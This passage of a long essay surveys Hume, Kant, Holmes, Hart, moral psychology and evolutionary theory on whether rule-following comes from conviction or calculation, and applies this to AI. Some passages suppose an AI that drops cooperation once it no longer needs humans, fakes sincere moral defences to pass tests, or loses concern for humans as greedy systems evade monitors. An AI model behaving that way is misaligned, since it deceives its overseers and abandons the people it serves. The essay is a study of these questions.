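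Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, defends Hume by arguing that his duties of humanity are no weaker than his duties of justice. Hume thinks a father is obliged to look after his children and a rich man to share some of what he doesn't need. People blame a neglectful father at least as strongly as a man who won't pay his debts. In Hume's day the law required every British parish to support its destitute, and local property taxes paid for it. On Sugden's reading, justice and humanity differ only in the causes of the feelings behind them.

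Sugden is probably right about Hume, but his examples all involve third parties. Neighbours blame the bad father, and the law makes the ratepayer pay. The same might happen among Hume's masters if some were kind and had influence over the others. It wouldn't help creatures living under a single master who cared about nobody's opinion.

### How interest becomes virtue, and the man it doesn't reach

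Hume nevertheless rejected the idea that people keep the rules of justice only because it pays. In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), he asks why he should repay a loan. If the motive were self-interest, people would be honest only when it served them. The motive can't be concern for the public either, because a borrower would still owe the money if the loan were secret. Hume's solution, as Sugden reconstructs it, has two stages.

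The practice starts from self-interest, with nothing moral involved at this stage. Two men in a rowing boat pull together without promising each other anything, because each sees that rowing is worthwhile only if the other rows too. In the same way, I leave you your goods as long as you leave me mine, and the rule spreads as people discover how inconvenient it is to break it. According to Sugden, such a rule is a convention when everyone follows it and expects the others to, each person prefers to follow it if the others do, everyone is better off than with no rule at all, and people know all this about one another.

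Sympathy then turns the rule into a virtue. In a large society, people are tempted to steal because one theft does little visible damage. But bystanders who see someone robbed share the victim's distress, even when they lose nothing themselves, and they come to disapprove of theft as such. They also apply the standard to themselves because, in Hume's words (quoted by Sugden), the general rule "reaches beyond those instances, from which it arose". Hume still thinks large societies need governments to enforce the rules. But the disapproval doesn't come from calculating one's own losses, so it can survive without them. Hume's account therefore explains how a rule could arise from need and persist after the need is gone, at least among creatures who already feel sympathy.

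Sugden thinks the same process could extend a rule to people who have nothing to offer. His example is a group of workmen who take up a collection whenever one of them is ill. Their rule "everyone who is well should contribute" could easily become "everyone who is well should contribute if they can", which covers a man who will never be able to pay in. Peter Vanderschraaf, to whom Sugden is replying, counts this as justice for mutual advantage. Sugden disagrees, because the able workmen gain nothing by including him and do so out of humanity.

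In the *Conclusion* of the *Enquiry*, Hume imagines a man without these feelings, a "sensible knave" who agrees that honesty is the best policy as a general rule but cheats whenever he finds a safe exception. Unlike the Foole, he doesn't want a kingdom, and he wants everyone else to stay honest, so Hobbes's warnings about rebellion don't apply to him.

Hume admits that if the knave thinks his reasoning needs an answer, it will be hard to find one that convinces him. If the thought of treachery doesn't repel him, he has lost a considerable motive to virtue, and we should expect him to act accordingly. But Hume adds that knaves tend to get greedy and give themselves away. He says that even those who are never caught have traded a good conscience for "worthless toys and gewgaws", when the best pleasures, such as conversation, study and health, cost almost nothing. *Justice, Happiness, and the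 Sensible Knave (2013)* reads this as an argument that a modest, cultivated life is more pleasant and more secure. On that reading, the argument gives a knave a reason to reform only if he can enjoy such a life and would miss his peace of mind. Sugden notes that Hume had claimed in the *Treatise* that injustice is always against a person's long-term interest, and suspects that he later had doubts.

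### Kant's alternative

Hume thought argument could go no further than this. In an appendix to the *Enquiry* (*An Enquiry into the Sources of Morals* in Jonathan Bennett's modern English version), he argues that we use reason to work out what our actions will lead to, but care about the results only because of feeling, and that what a species feels depends on how it is made. In the *Treatise*, Hume had already rejected the view that right and wrong are the same for every rational being and bind even God.

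Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) revives much of that view. Kant says that the command not to lie holds for all rational beings, not just humans. He describes a shopkeeper who charges a child the same price as everyone else because a reputation for honesty is good for trade. The shopkeeper does what duty requires, but his action has no moral worth, because he would have acted differently if trade had required it. For Kant, a moral requirement must hold whatever the agent wants or fears. He calls this a categorical imperative and states it in several ways, two of which matter here because they treat powerful agents differently.

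One version of Kant's categorical imperative is to act only on principles that we could will everyone to follow. A man who borrows money on a promise he knows he can't keep fails this test, because if everyone did it, nobody would believe such promises. Kant also applies the test to a prosperous man who decides never to help anyone. A world of such people could exist, Kant says, but the man can't will it, since he may one day need help himself. That argument depends on mutual need, and around 1840 Arthur Schopenhauer objected that a man sure of always being the stronger party could happily will such a world. Robbing the weak also passes the test too easily, because it doesn't rely on trust and so would still work if every strong person did it. According to the chapter *Schopenhauer*, he concluded that reason by itself requires only consistency, which is compatible with any content, and that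 morality rests on compassion.

The other version does better. It tells us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. By humanity Kant means roughly the capacity to set goals and act for reasons. He argues that each of us treats our own existence as mattering in itself on account of this capacity, and that every other rational being does so on the same ground. If the capacity gives me a claim to respect, it gives you one too. Strength doesn't come into the argument, and neither does the chance that you might hurt or help me. Hume's weak creatures are rational, so Kant would have to grant them the same standing as their masters. (Animals do worse, since the *Groundwork* classes beings without reason as things.)

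This binds an agent only if the agent acts for reasons and thinks its goals are worth pursuing because it chose them, not merely because it wants them. The agent must also accept that its choices have this authority because of a capacity it shares with others, including humans. The knave would object that his goals matter to him and yours matter to you, and that he can stop there without contradicting himself. Kantians reply that "because they are mine" is no reason at all, since anyone could say it. Philosophers still disagree about who is right.

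Even an agent who accepted every step of Kant's argument might not be moved by it. Kant says that recognizing the moral law produces a feeling of respect that comes from reason alone, not from sympathy or fear. Near the end of the *Groundwork*, he admits that no human being can explain how reason produces this feeling.

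## Following a rule from conviction or from calculation: law and psychology since 1897

Kant's shopkeeper charged everyone a fair price because it was good for trade, and no customer could have told him from an honest man. In *The Path of the Law*, a speech at Boston University's law school in January 1897, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised students to look at the law as a similar character would. He said that anyone who wants to know the law and nothing else must see it as a "bad man" does, who cares only about the material consequences. A good man also finds reasons for his conduct in "the vaguer sanctions of conscience". The bad man wants to know what the Massachusetts courts are likely to do to him, and Holmes defined the law as predictions of what courts will do.

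Holmes thought lawyers confuse legal duties with moral ones because the law borrows so many words from morals, and he used the bad man to separate the two, not to advise anyone to live that way. Luban (1997), in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, argues that Holmes's taste for radical rhetoric led him to overstate his conclusions. Still, the bad man clearly illustrates instrumental rule-following. He might obey every law until he dies, but he would stop at once if he found Gyges' ring and could break the law unseen.

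### Hart's internal point of view

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that theories built around sanctions leave out people who obey a rule because it is the rule. He called their attitude the internal point of view. Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, explains the idea by comparing rules with habits. People who habitually say "um" don't criticize themselves for saying it less than usual. But if a group has a rule that men take off their hats in church, its members object to a man who keeps his on, and they think the objection is fair.

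On Shapiro's reading, a person who accepts a rule intends to follow it, criticizes people who break it, doesn't object when others make the same criticism, and uses words such as "ought" and "wrong" when criticizing. The bad man has only the intention to follow the rule, and only while he expects punishment for breaking it. If he thought he could escape punishment, he would consider himself free to disobey.

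Hart also argued that a legal system can't consist entirely of bad men. Its officials, at least, must accept the rules that settle what counts as law, or there would be no courts for the bad man to worry about. This is a problem for the view that fear alone keeps order, because the threat of punishment depends on officials to carry it out.

However, Hart didn't claim that these officials act from moral conviction. He thought people might accept a system of rules out of concern for others, from unexamined tradition, because they want to do as others do, or because they have calculated that doing so serves their long-term interests. Shapiro adds that a judge might apply the law just to collect a salary. Acceptance in Hart's sense is therefore weaker than an internalized norm.

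The most relevant case is honesty based on long-term interest. Suppose a merchant decides that honesty will be profitable over her lifetime and then stops calculating. She keeps her word even when a particular lie would make her money, and she feels entitled to criticize liars. She would act differently from someone honest by conviction only if she noticed that honesty as a whole had stopped being profitable. An AI that no longer needed humans would be in that position, because the change would affect its whole policy of cooperating with them. Most experiments on honesty don't test this, because they offer people a single tempting exception.

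### Scales of moral motivation

Psychologists have tried to rank the reasons people give for following rules. From the late 1950s the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg asked boys about dilemmas such as whether a man should steal a drug he can't afford in order to save his dying wife. He scored their reasons, regardless of their answers, on a scale of six stages. The lowest two are fear of punishment and the exchange of favours, the motives that contractarians build on. At the third stage people want the approval of those around them, and at the fourth they want to maintain law and order. The last two stages appeal to a social contract and to universal principles.

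Carol Gilligan, a psychologist who had worked with Kohlberg, objected in 1982 that he had derived his stages from interviews with males and undervalued moral reasoning based on care. A criticism more relevant to telling conviction from calculation is that people who reason well about a dilemma don't always do what they judge to be right. *Embracing the Complexity of Moral Action* discusses this problem as the judgment-action gap. Kohlberg expected people to act on their principles because inconsistency is uncomfortable. Other psychologists add moral identity, which means seeing being moral as part of who you are. Holmes's bad man could do well in Kohlberg's interviews just by knowing which reasons sound good.

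Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, American psychologists who developed their theory of motivation from the 1970s onwards, instead ranked motives by how fully people have made them their own. A parent who always collects her child from day care on time may do it to avoid a fine, which Deci and Ryan call external regulation. She may do it because she would feel guilty otherwise (introjection), or because she thinks the teacher's evening matters (identification). The scale ends with integration, where punctuality fits with all her other values, such as being considerate to people who work for her.

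Identification and integration are close to the kind of internalization that matters here. Introjection is harder to classify. The parent who is punctual out of guilt will be on time even if nobody is checking, because her own guilt would punish her for being late, but she could also avoid that punishment by finding a way not to feel guilty.

### Why people in Chicago obeyed the law

The psychologist Tom Tyler tested how well Holmes's "bad man," who obeys the law only to avoid punishment, describes ordinary citizens. Hamilton (1991) summarizes the design in *Understanding Legal Compliance*. In the spring of 1984, interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents for about 25 minutes each, and a year later they interviewed 804 of them again. Tyler compared three possible influences on everyday obedience: how likely people thought punishment was, whether they thought breaking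 the law was morally wrong, and whether they saw the authorities as legitimate, meaning entitled to obedience.

Tyler, in *Obeying the Law in America*, reports that morality had the strongest influence on whether people obey the law, followed by legitimacy and then the risk of punishment. He also describes people in a Chicago traffic court whose cases were dismissed, leaving them with no fine and no record. That outcome would have satisfied a bad man, but they were angry because they had wanted a hearing. *Legitimacy versus morality* used online questionnaires from 1,000 drivers in Shanghai and also found that morality had the strongest influence, for laws ranging from illegal downloading to distracted driving. The severity of punishment also mattered in Shanghai, but the perceived risk of arrest had no significant effect.

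These studies relied on self-reports. Someone who often parks illegally may decide afterwards that there's nothing wrong with it, so that the behaviour shapes the moral view. Interviewing the same people twice helps to separate cause from effect, but Hamilton warns that other causal models could fit the same data and that Tyler's results from the repeat interviews most need replication. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, dispute a further claim often drawn from this research, that fair treatment by the police makes people more law-abiding. Their criticism doesn't affect Tyler's ranking of the three motives.

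The ranking also comes from a city with police and courts, where everyone faced some risk of punishment. Tyler found that whether people thought this risk was high or low made little difference to how much they obeyed the law. This is evidence against the claim that people obey *only* from fear, but it doesn't show how much obedience would survive without enforcement.

### Batson's coin

The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues got closer to the conditions of Gyges' ring, though for small stakes. *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie, 2015) describes how each participant divided two tasks between themselves and a stranger. One was easy and could earn a ticket for a $30 raffle, while the other was tedious and earned nothing. Participants decided alone behind a closed door, and were told that they would never meet the stranger, who wouldn't know that anyone had made a choice.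 Sixteen out of 20 took the better task. On average, they rated the morality of their choice 4.4 on a nine-point scale, while those who gave the better task away rated theirs 8.4.

The researchers then told a new group that earlier participants had thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance, and provided a coin. Ten out of 20 flipped it, and nine of those ten ended up with the better task. With a fair coin, that would happen in only about one in a hundred experiments. If five of them lost the toss, as expected, about four of those five ignored the result. Nine of the ten who didn't flip also took the better task. Yet those who flipped rated their choice at 7.11, compared with 3.56 among those who didn't.

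The researchers then labelled the two sides of the coin, in case the flippers had persuaded themselves that heads meant whatever suited them, but the assignments were just as lopsided. They also watched secretly through a gap in the paper covering a window. The participants they saw cheat rated themselves at 5.56, still higher than the 3.89 from people who had simply taken the better task.

A mirror on the wall made more difference than the labels. With it there, the flippers stopped cheating, and the share of non-flippers who took the better task fell to 62 per cent. But the mirror had this effect only if the researchers had mentioned fairness beforehand. *Moral Hypocrisy*, the original report of these experiments, found that without that mention, self-awareness led people to adjust their moral standards to fit their behaviour. Four participants said the most moral choice was to give themselves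 the better task.

In *Moral masquerades*, Batson (2008) concludes that he and his colleagues found little evidence that people want to be moral, but considerable evidence that they want to appear moral without making the sacrifices morality requires. They keep up the appearance partly for themselves, since participants were supposed to be alone in the room. *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?* adds a kinder possibility, that some people sincerely intend to be fair but give up when they see what they would lose. This may explain why, when poor performance on a task could bring electric shocks, only 30 per cent flipped the coin and everyone took the better task.

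Sie doubts that the participants did anything wrong. If two people helping a stranger pick up her shopping both see a valuable bracelet at the same moment, it seems natural to toss for it. Someone who gets there first and sees it alone has no such duty, and Batson's participants were arguably more like that person. *Hypocrites Or Maligned Cooperative Participants?* similarly argues that Batson mistook a conflict between two moral norms for selfishness. This is a good defence of the participants who never tossed the coin, but a much weaker one of those who chose to toss it and then ignored the result. Only a handful did this, but they fit Deci and Ryan's introjection well, since they avoided the guilt without being fair.

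### Fines at the day-care centres

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied parents who arrived late at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in the first half of 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and when a parent was late a teacher had to wait with the child. The contract didn't mention any penalty. The researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks, and then six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (under $3) per child for delays of ten minutes or more. The fine lasted 12 weeks, and the counting continued until four weeks after it ended.

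The table gives the average number of late pickups per centre per week, calculated from Gneezy and Rustichini's figures.

| | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in force at six centres | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six centres with the fine** | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| **Four centres without it** | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Parents' lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. One explanation is that parents had felt they shouldn't take advantage of a teacher's kindness, and the fine turned her time into something they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini summarize the lasting effect as "Once a commodity, always a commodity." If that explanation is right, the parents had a norm of restraint, and pricing lateness destroyed it. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, warn more generally that threats can undermine people's own commitment to norms.

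The other explanation doesn't involve a norm. The contract hadn't said what would happen to parents who were often late, so they may have feared something serious, such as the centre expelling their child. When the fine was introduced, they would then have learned that the worst penalty was 10 shekels. Gneezy and Rustichini say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. So even a field experiment with good records couldn't distinguish parents who cared about the teacher from those who feared the manager.

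The finding may not be general either. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described a version of the situation to people in an online survey. Fines reduced the lateness people expected of themselves, and their moral view of lateness didn't shift as the kindness explanation predicts. But people may misjudge how they would behave on a busy afternoon, so this is weaker evidence than the behaviour of real parents.

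### Signs that a norm is internalized

These studies suggest five signs to look for. An agent that only calculates could imitate all five, though some are harder to imitate than others.

1. **The norm holds when nobody is watching.** Batson's closed door was a test of this. But the door wasn't as private as it seemed, and a suspicious participant would have been right to behave. A patient agent needs very little suspicion, since in the repeated game even a small chance of discovery can keep it cooperating.

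2. **It holds when the partner is useless.** An agent with the norm treats people well even if they can neither help nor harm it. A calculating agent may do the same to impress third parties, as Kant's shopkeeper did by giving a child the right price. It may also think that the partner could become useful later. A good test therefore has to rule out an audience and a future as well as choosing a weak partner.

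3. **It survives the removal of the reward or penalty.** A calculating agent will pass for a while if it hasn't noticed the change or expects the incentive to come back. Short trials can be very misleading here. In the first week of the Haifa fine, late pickups at the six centres fell to an average of 6.5, and anyone who had stopped counting then would have reported that fines work. Two weeks later the average was 14.2.

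4. **It extends to new cases.** A parent who cares about the teacher's evening will also try not to keep the piano teacher waiting, though no rule mentions piano teachers. This sign helps to rule out mere habit, which can keep people obedient in an empty room but gives them no guidance in an unfamiliar one. It is less good at ruling out calculation. An ambitious employee can work out what the boss would approve of in a situation that nobody has discussed, and for that he has to understand the norm about as well as a sincere colleague does.

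5. **The agent defends it on reflection.** Someone with an internalized norm still endorses it after thinking about where it came from and what it costs. This is the cheapest sign to fake, since it takes only words, and a language model has read more defences of honesty than any human has. The defence can also be sincere and still prove little, as with Batson's participants in front of the mirror, who changed their principles to suit what they had done.

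Failing one of these tests doesn't show that an agent was calculating all along. People who sincerely hold a norm sometimes break it when following it would require a large sacrifice, and they often regret it afterwards. A calculating agent would regret only a miscalculation, though it could pretend to regret breaking the norm.

In the most informative test, the agent is sure that it can break the rule without any harm to itself, now or later, and has something substantial to gain, while the researcher can still see what it does. Batson managed this with a door, a hole in some paper and a raffle ticket. Such a test would be much harder to arrange for the merchant who adopted honesty as a lifelong policy, because she would have to believe that honesty no longer benefited her at all.

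## How evolution could turn reciprocity into concern for others, 1964–2019

Natural selection can favour animals that help others because helping leads, on average, to more surviving offspring. The animals never have to work this out, so they roughly resemble the merchant who decides that honesty is profitable and then stops calculating. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) defines a cooperator as an individual who gives up an amount *c* of reproductive success so that another gains an amount *b*. In a population that mixes freely, individuals who take help and give none do better than those who give it. As in the prisoner's dilemma, this leads to a worse result for everyone, because the helpers die out even though a population made up entirely of helpers would have done best.

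### When helping pays

In 1964 the British biologist William Hamilton showed that a gene for helping relatives can spread because the relatives may carry copies of it. Helping can evolve if *r* > *c*/*b*, where *r* is the probability that two animals share a gene by descent (1/2 for brothers and 1/8 for cousins), *c* is the number of offspring the giver loses by helping, and *b* is the number the receiver gains. If the giver loses one offspring and the receiver gains three, helping a brother is worth 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 offspring to the giver's genes, more than the one lost, but helping a cousin is worth only 0.375. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had joked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins, who would together carry, on average, as many copies of his genes as he did.

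Kin selection can't explain help between unrelated animals. Trivers (1971), in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, proposed that such help can evolve if the receiver is likely to return it. The condition is *w* > *c*/*b*, where *w* is the probability that the two will meet again, *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* is the benefit to the receiver. If the benefit is three times the cost, the chance of another meeting must be better than one in three. (With these payoffs, the threshold for GRIM in the repeated game is the same.) Stevens and Duque (2016) describe an experiment with flycatchers, small birds that gang up on owls. Each pair could help either neighbours who had helped them before or neighbours who had refused. Of 32 pairs, 30 attacked the owl near their earlier helpers, two stayed at the nest, and none helped the refusers.

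Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments in which computer programs sent in by entrants played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds it loses to a constant defector by 9 points to 14. But two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each, while two defectors earn 10 each. A tit-for-tat player who meets one opponent of each kind finishes with 39 points, and a defector with 24.

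Tit-for-tat copes badly with mistakes because one accidental defection can set off a long run of retaliation. Nowak reports that win-stay, lose-shift is better at keeping cooperation going once it exists. Under this strategy, a player repeats a move that turned out well and changes one that turned out badly. The strategy works between players who can hurt each other, but against someone who never hits back, an accidental defection earns 5 points, a very good result, so the player keeps defecting.

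Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund extended the theory to people who will never meet again. In indirect reciprocity, someone who helps gains a good reputation, and third parties reward it. The condition for cooperation is then *q* > *c*/*b*, where *q* is the probability of knowing another person's reputation. Nowak compares direct reciprocity to barter and reputation to money. The recipient doesn't have to be able to repay anybody, so this is the first kind of reciprocity that could protect the weak.

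How well reputation protects helpless people depends on what earns a good one. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) found that evolution in their model led to a rule under which people gain a good reputation by helping those with good reputations or refusing to help those with bad ones, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite. A helpless person benefits from this rule only while the community considers them good.

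### Why a trait evolved and what moves its bearer

These conditions specify when helping spreads, but not what the helper wants. In *A mutualistic approach to morality*, Baumard, André and Sperber (2013) distinguish the "why" question about morality, which concerns its effects on reproduction, from the "how" question, about the psychology that produces moral behaviour. People desire sex because ancestors who desired it left more children, but couples who use contraception desire it too. The motive can survive even when people deliberately prevent the reproduction that explains it.

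Parental care is the clearest example of human concern that never depended on reciprocity or mutual vulnerability. A newborn can't repay its parents or threaten them, and through most of history a large share of children died before they could do either. Hamilton's condition includes the cost to the parent, the benefit to the child and their relatedness, but not anything the child might do in return. So the claim that human morality rests on mutual need is wrong about this part of morality, even as a historical claim. Adoptive parents often love children unrelated to them, which shows that the feeling can extend well beyond its evolved function.

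Baumard and colleagues reply that parental instinct isn't moral in itself, because morality requires impartiality and parents favour their own children at other people's expense. That is true of the instinct, but the feelings behind it also extend to other people's children, as when Mencius's onlooker is alarmed for somebody else's infant. In a comment published with Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse's *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), the economist Herbert Gintis suggests that early humans became more inclined to help others partly because they raised children cooperatively.

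### Being worth choosing

Baumard and colleagues use partner choice to explain fairness between unrelated adults. Unlike Axelrod's programs, which had to play whomever they met, people can leave their partners. An ethnographer of the Chenchu, a hunter-gatherer people in India, wrote that a quarrelsome man usually had two or three other groups he could join, but might find that none would put up with him for long.

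The freedom to leave also affects how people share. Suppose two foragers together bring home 10 kilos of meat, and either could get 5 kilos by working with someone else. Neither will accept less than 5, even if one could easily beat the other in a fight. But if one of them had no other partner and would get 1 kilo alone, the other could offer 2 kilos and keep 8. Baumard and colleagues accept the implication that where people have no outside options, a power struggle decides the shares, and very unfair arrangements can be stable.

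Warneken objects in *From partner choice to equity* that partner choice explains why people reward merit, but human fairness also involves setting merit aside to help the needy. Baumard and colleagues compare informal help to a mutual insurance company, in which everyone pays and only the unlucky collect. Such an arrangement covers a contributor who falls ill but, like the collection among Sugden's workmen, it covers someone who could never have paid in only if people have some other motive to help him.

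Partner choice as described so far might have produced only people who cooperate out of calculation. Baumard and colleagues explain the next step by comparing two people with equally good records. Bob respects other people's interests when it benefits him, and Ann does so because she values it. Anyone choosing a partner should prefer Ann, since she is less likely to cheat when she could do so safely. Baumard and colleagues also quote Trivers, who thought selection might favour distrust of people who make amends out of calculation, because they may cheat later, for example "because the cheated individual is unlikely to survive". Someone who is decent only to people who can retaliate would behave this way.

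Ann gains from her sincerity only if others can recognize it. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that they often can, because the outward signs of emotions such as guilt are hard to fake. He held that these emotions commit people to keeping promises they would profit from breaking. Baumard and colleagues cite an experiment in which 122 secondary-school students played an anonymous dictator game, where one person divides a sum and the other must accept the division. The students then guessed what their classmates had done and did better than chance, especially with friends. The more generous students also tended to be friends with one another. Doing better than chance may reflect only a modest ability to spot sincerity, but even that gives Ann some advantage.

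Ann also avoids Bob's mistakes. Suppose Bob cheats whenever he thinks nobody is watching, and usually gains 2 points. One time in 50 he is wrong, and he loses 200 points' worth of future partnerships. Over 50 opportunities he gains about 100 points and loses 200, so he would have done better to be like Ann. If he were wrong only one time in 200, he would gain about 400 points for every 200 he lost, and cheating would benefit him. This part of the case for sincerity therefore depends on people being rather poor at calculating risks, and it is weaker for an agent that calculates better.

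Communities may also refuse to accept excuses when people can't know one another's motives. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of roommates who clean "when they can". One of them can always claim to be overworked, but that is harder to get away with if Sunday is her day to clean. Suppose that, in the paper's model, a person loses 0.5 by contributing and gains 2 from the next person's trust. Under a rule with no exceptions, people contribute if they give the future a weight of at least 0.25. If four out of ten false excuses succeed, the required weight rises to about 0.42. Lie-Panis and colleagues think this helps to explain why people treat many moral rules as duties that nobody may weigh against the consequences. But people in the model still calculate whether to contribute, so it explains why communities demand unconditional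 rules better than it explains why anyone sincerely holds them.

In *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), the psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that early humans came to depend on partners for food, which gave each of them a stake in the other's survival. Hunting together also taught them that a role's standards apply to whoever fills it, so each could see a partner as an equal. Larger groups later extended these attitudes to everyone who shared their culture. Tomasello's assumptions about need are close to Glaucon's and Hobbes's, but he thinks this history left people with real concern for their partners.

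### Bullies, punishment and conscience

People can avoid a cheat by finding another partner, but a bully can follow them. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that hunter-gatherers stay roughly equal by joining forces against anyone who tries to dominate them. They begin with ridicule, and in extreme cases they expel or kill him. In his comment on the survey by Curry and colleagues, Gintis adds that hunting weapons made this much easier, since any man could kill any other in his sleep. Hobbes had used the same fact to explain why people should agree to a government, and Boehm used it to explain how people evolved a conscience. In Boehm's account, those who couldn't restrain themselves left fewer descendants.

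In *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), the primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that such executions tamed the human species over hundreds of thousands of years, leaving people slow to lose their tempers and anxious about what others think. He also points out that the ability to plan an execution lets people plan a massacre. Coalitions prefer to attack when they greatly outnumber their victims and run little risk. If Wrangham is right, this history made humans unusually peaceful in everyday life but left them dangerous to people who can't fight back.

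Fear of the group might have favoured better liars. Gintis (2003), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism*, modelled how holding norms for their own sake could become common instead. He starts with norms that benefit the person who holds them, such as hygiene and planning ahead. Suppose that the capacity to internalize norms reduces fitness by 5 per cent, while a useful norm raises it by 20 per cent. People who internalize the norm then have a fitness of 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14, compared with 1 for people who can't internalize norms. Altruistic norms can "hitchhike" on this capacity, because people absorb both kinds from parents and elders. If an altruistic norm reduces fitness by another 3 per cent, the result is about 1.11, which is still above 1.

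Someone who absorbed only the useful norm would do better than either, at 1.14, so altruism also needs steady teaching. In Gintis's model, altruism is stable if, when nearly everyone holds the altruistic norm, social pressure converts more than 3 per cent of those who didn't learn it at home. The capacity to internalize norms is harder to establish, because random mating dilutes it while it is rare. Without some other advantage, it would spread only if the useful norm more than doubled fitness.

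Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, simulated groups whose members decide whether to join in collective work and whether to punish those who don't. At first the simulated people care only about material payoffs, but the weight they give to norms can evolve. This weight rose under a wide range of conditions, and much more easily when groups promoted the punishment of free riders, while promoting participation alone was not effective. The weight usually evolved to an intermediate level, which suggests people who will accept some loss to keep a norm but will break it if the loss is too great, much like Batson's participants when electric shocks were at stake. In some runs a small minority would make extreme sacrifices for the group, and another minority ignored norms altogether.

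Punishment can help to produce people who behave well without it, though not necessarily towards everyone. *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* (2021) notes that people may also internalize a norm of defection. *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies* describes a simulation in which people who could internalize a norm of cooperation worked together, then fought in pairs over the proceeds. They began as equals and ended up in a cooperative society with a hierarchy.

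### What people praise in 60 societies

If morality evolved to support cooperation, people everywhere should praise cooperative behaviour. Curry and colleagues tested this with seven examples: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property. They searched ethnographies of 60 societies, a sample designed to represent all the main regions of the world, and found 3,460 paragraphs that might discuss morals. Two of the researchers read every paragraph, and a third reader who didn't know the hypothesis checked the relevant ones. Paragraphs presented one of the seven behaviours as good or bad in 962 cases, and as good in 961 of them. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired open theft as a sign that the thief wasn't intimidated.

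This is good evidence against the idea that moral values vary without limit. It is weaker evidence that morality consists of cooperation, because Curry and colleagues looked only for behaviour they already considered cooperative. The psychologist Paul Bloom commented that they would also have to show that people don't moralize anything else, and gave the treatment of corpses and sexual conduct as counterexamples. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban added the ban on selling kidneys, which stops deals that would benefit both sides.

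Curry and colleagues also disagree with Bloom about harm, and this disagreement matters more for the weak. Bloom suspects that hitting people is a basic wrong everywhere, and says even the youngest babies psychologists can test react against it. Curry and colleagues answer that harm is wrong when it is uncooperative, acceptable as punishment or self-defence, and morally neutral in some contests where one side's gain is the other's loss. If Bloom is right, a helpless stranger has a claim not to be hit even when nobody has any reason to cooperate with them. It is less clear what would protect that stranger on Curry and colleagues' view.

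The survey can't settle this because it wasn't designed to find out how people think the helpless should be treated. The readers found ample praise for sharing and generosity, but often couldn't classify it because they couldn't tell whether it concerned relatives, friends or people in general. Under their instructions, respect for property includes not stealing, "from your group at least". They found praise for fair division in only nine societies, and under the bargaining theory they cite, shares should be equal only when the two sides are equally powerful.

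### Learning the results without the history

A language model might acquire the motives this history produced without going through it, just as people can learn English without living through the Norman Conquest. Natural selection could establish concern for others only where that concern, or something linked to it, helped its bearers reproduce. A learner that imitates people doesn't have this constraint, so it could in principle pick up the concern as it now exists, including kindness to strangers who will never repay it.

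But a language model learns from what people wrote, and writing about a baby's cry is different from whatever makes the cry hard to bear. Some researchers, such as Steven Byrnes, think an AI would need built-in social drives to care about people as humans do.

Developers choose between versions of a model somewhat as foragers choose partners, keeping the ones that seem trustworthy. Among humans, this favoured Ann because Bob's face, his mistakes and gossip about him tended to reveal that he was calculating. A model has no face, and it can write convincingly about guilt whether or not anything in it works like guilt. Developers can examine its internal workings to some extent, but where they can't tell a sincere model from a calculating one, choosing the better-behaved model doesn't favour sincerity.

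In an individual, an evolved motive can outlast the need behind it. Over many generations, however, a trait that no longer helps its bearers can disappear, as eyes did in fish that colonized dark caves. Concern for humans could disappear from AI systems in a similar way if systems without it spread faster, as greedy systems do in Mohseni's model when monitors rarely catch them. No system would have to decide to stop caring, and a new generation of models takes months to arrive, not decades.

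## Gauthier's attempt to derive morality from self-interest, 1986

Evolution may have given people some real concern for their partners, but an argument that relies on this concern won't persuade anyone who lacks it. In *Morals by Agreement*, the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier (1986) tried to show that agents have reason to be moral whatever they want, even if they care nothing about how others fare. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, describes this as giving Hobbes's Foole a moral answer instead of a political one. Hobbes wanted a sovereign to punish people who broke their agreements, while Gauthier thought people who reasoned well enough would keep them without that threat. If he was right, the same reasoning should apply to an AI with no human feelings.

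### Straightforward and constrained maximizers

A straightforward maximizer always does whatever it expects to be best for itself. It follows rules only as a means to that end, so it defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

A constrained maximizer is willing to cooperate even when she would gain more by defecting. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, quotes Gauthier's definition, which sets two conditions. The terms must be close to those of a fair bargain, and she must expect to do better by cooperating, given how she thinks the others will behave, than she would if nobody cooperated. If she expects the others to defect, she defects too. *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) points out that Gauthier never defended cooperation in all circumstances.

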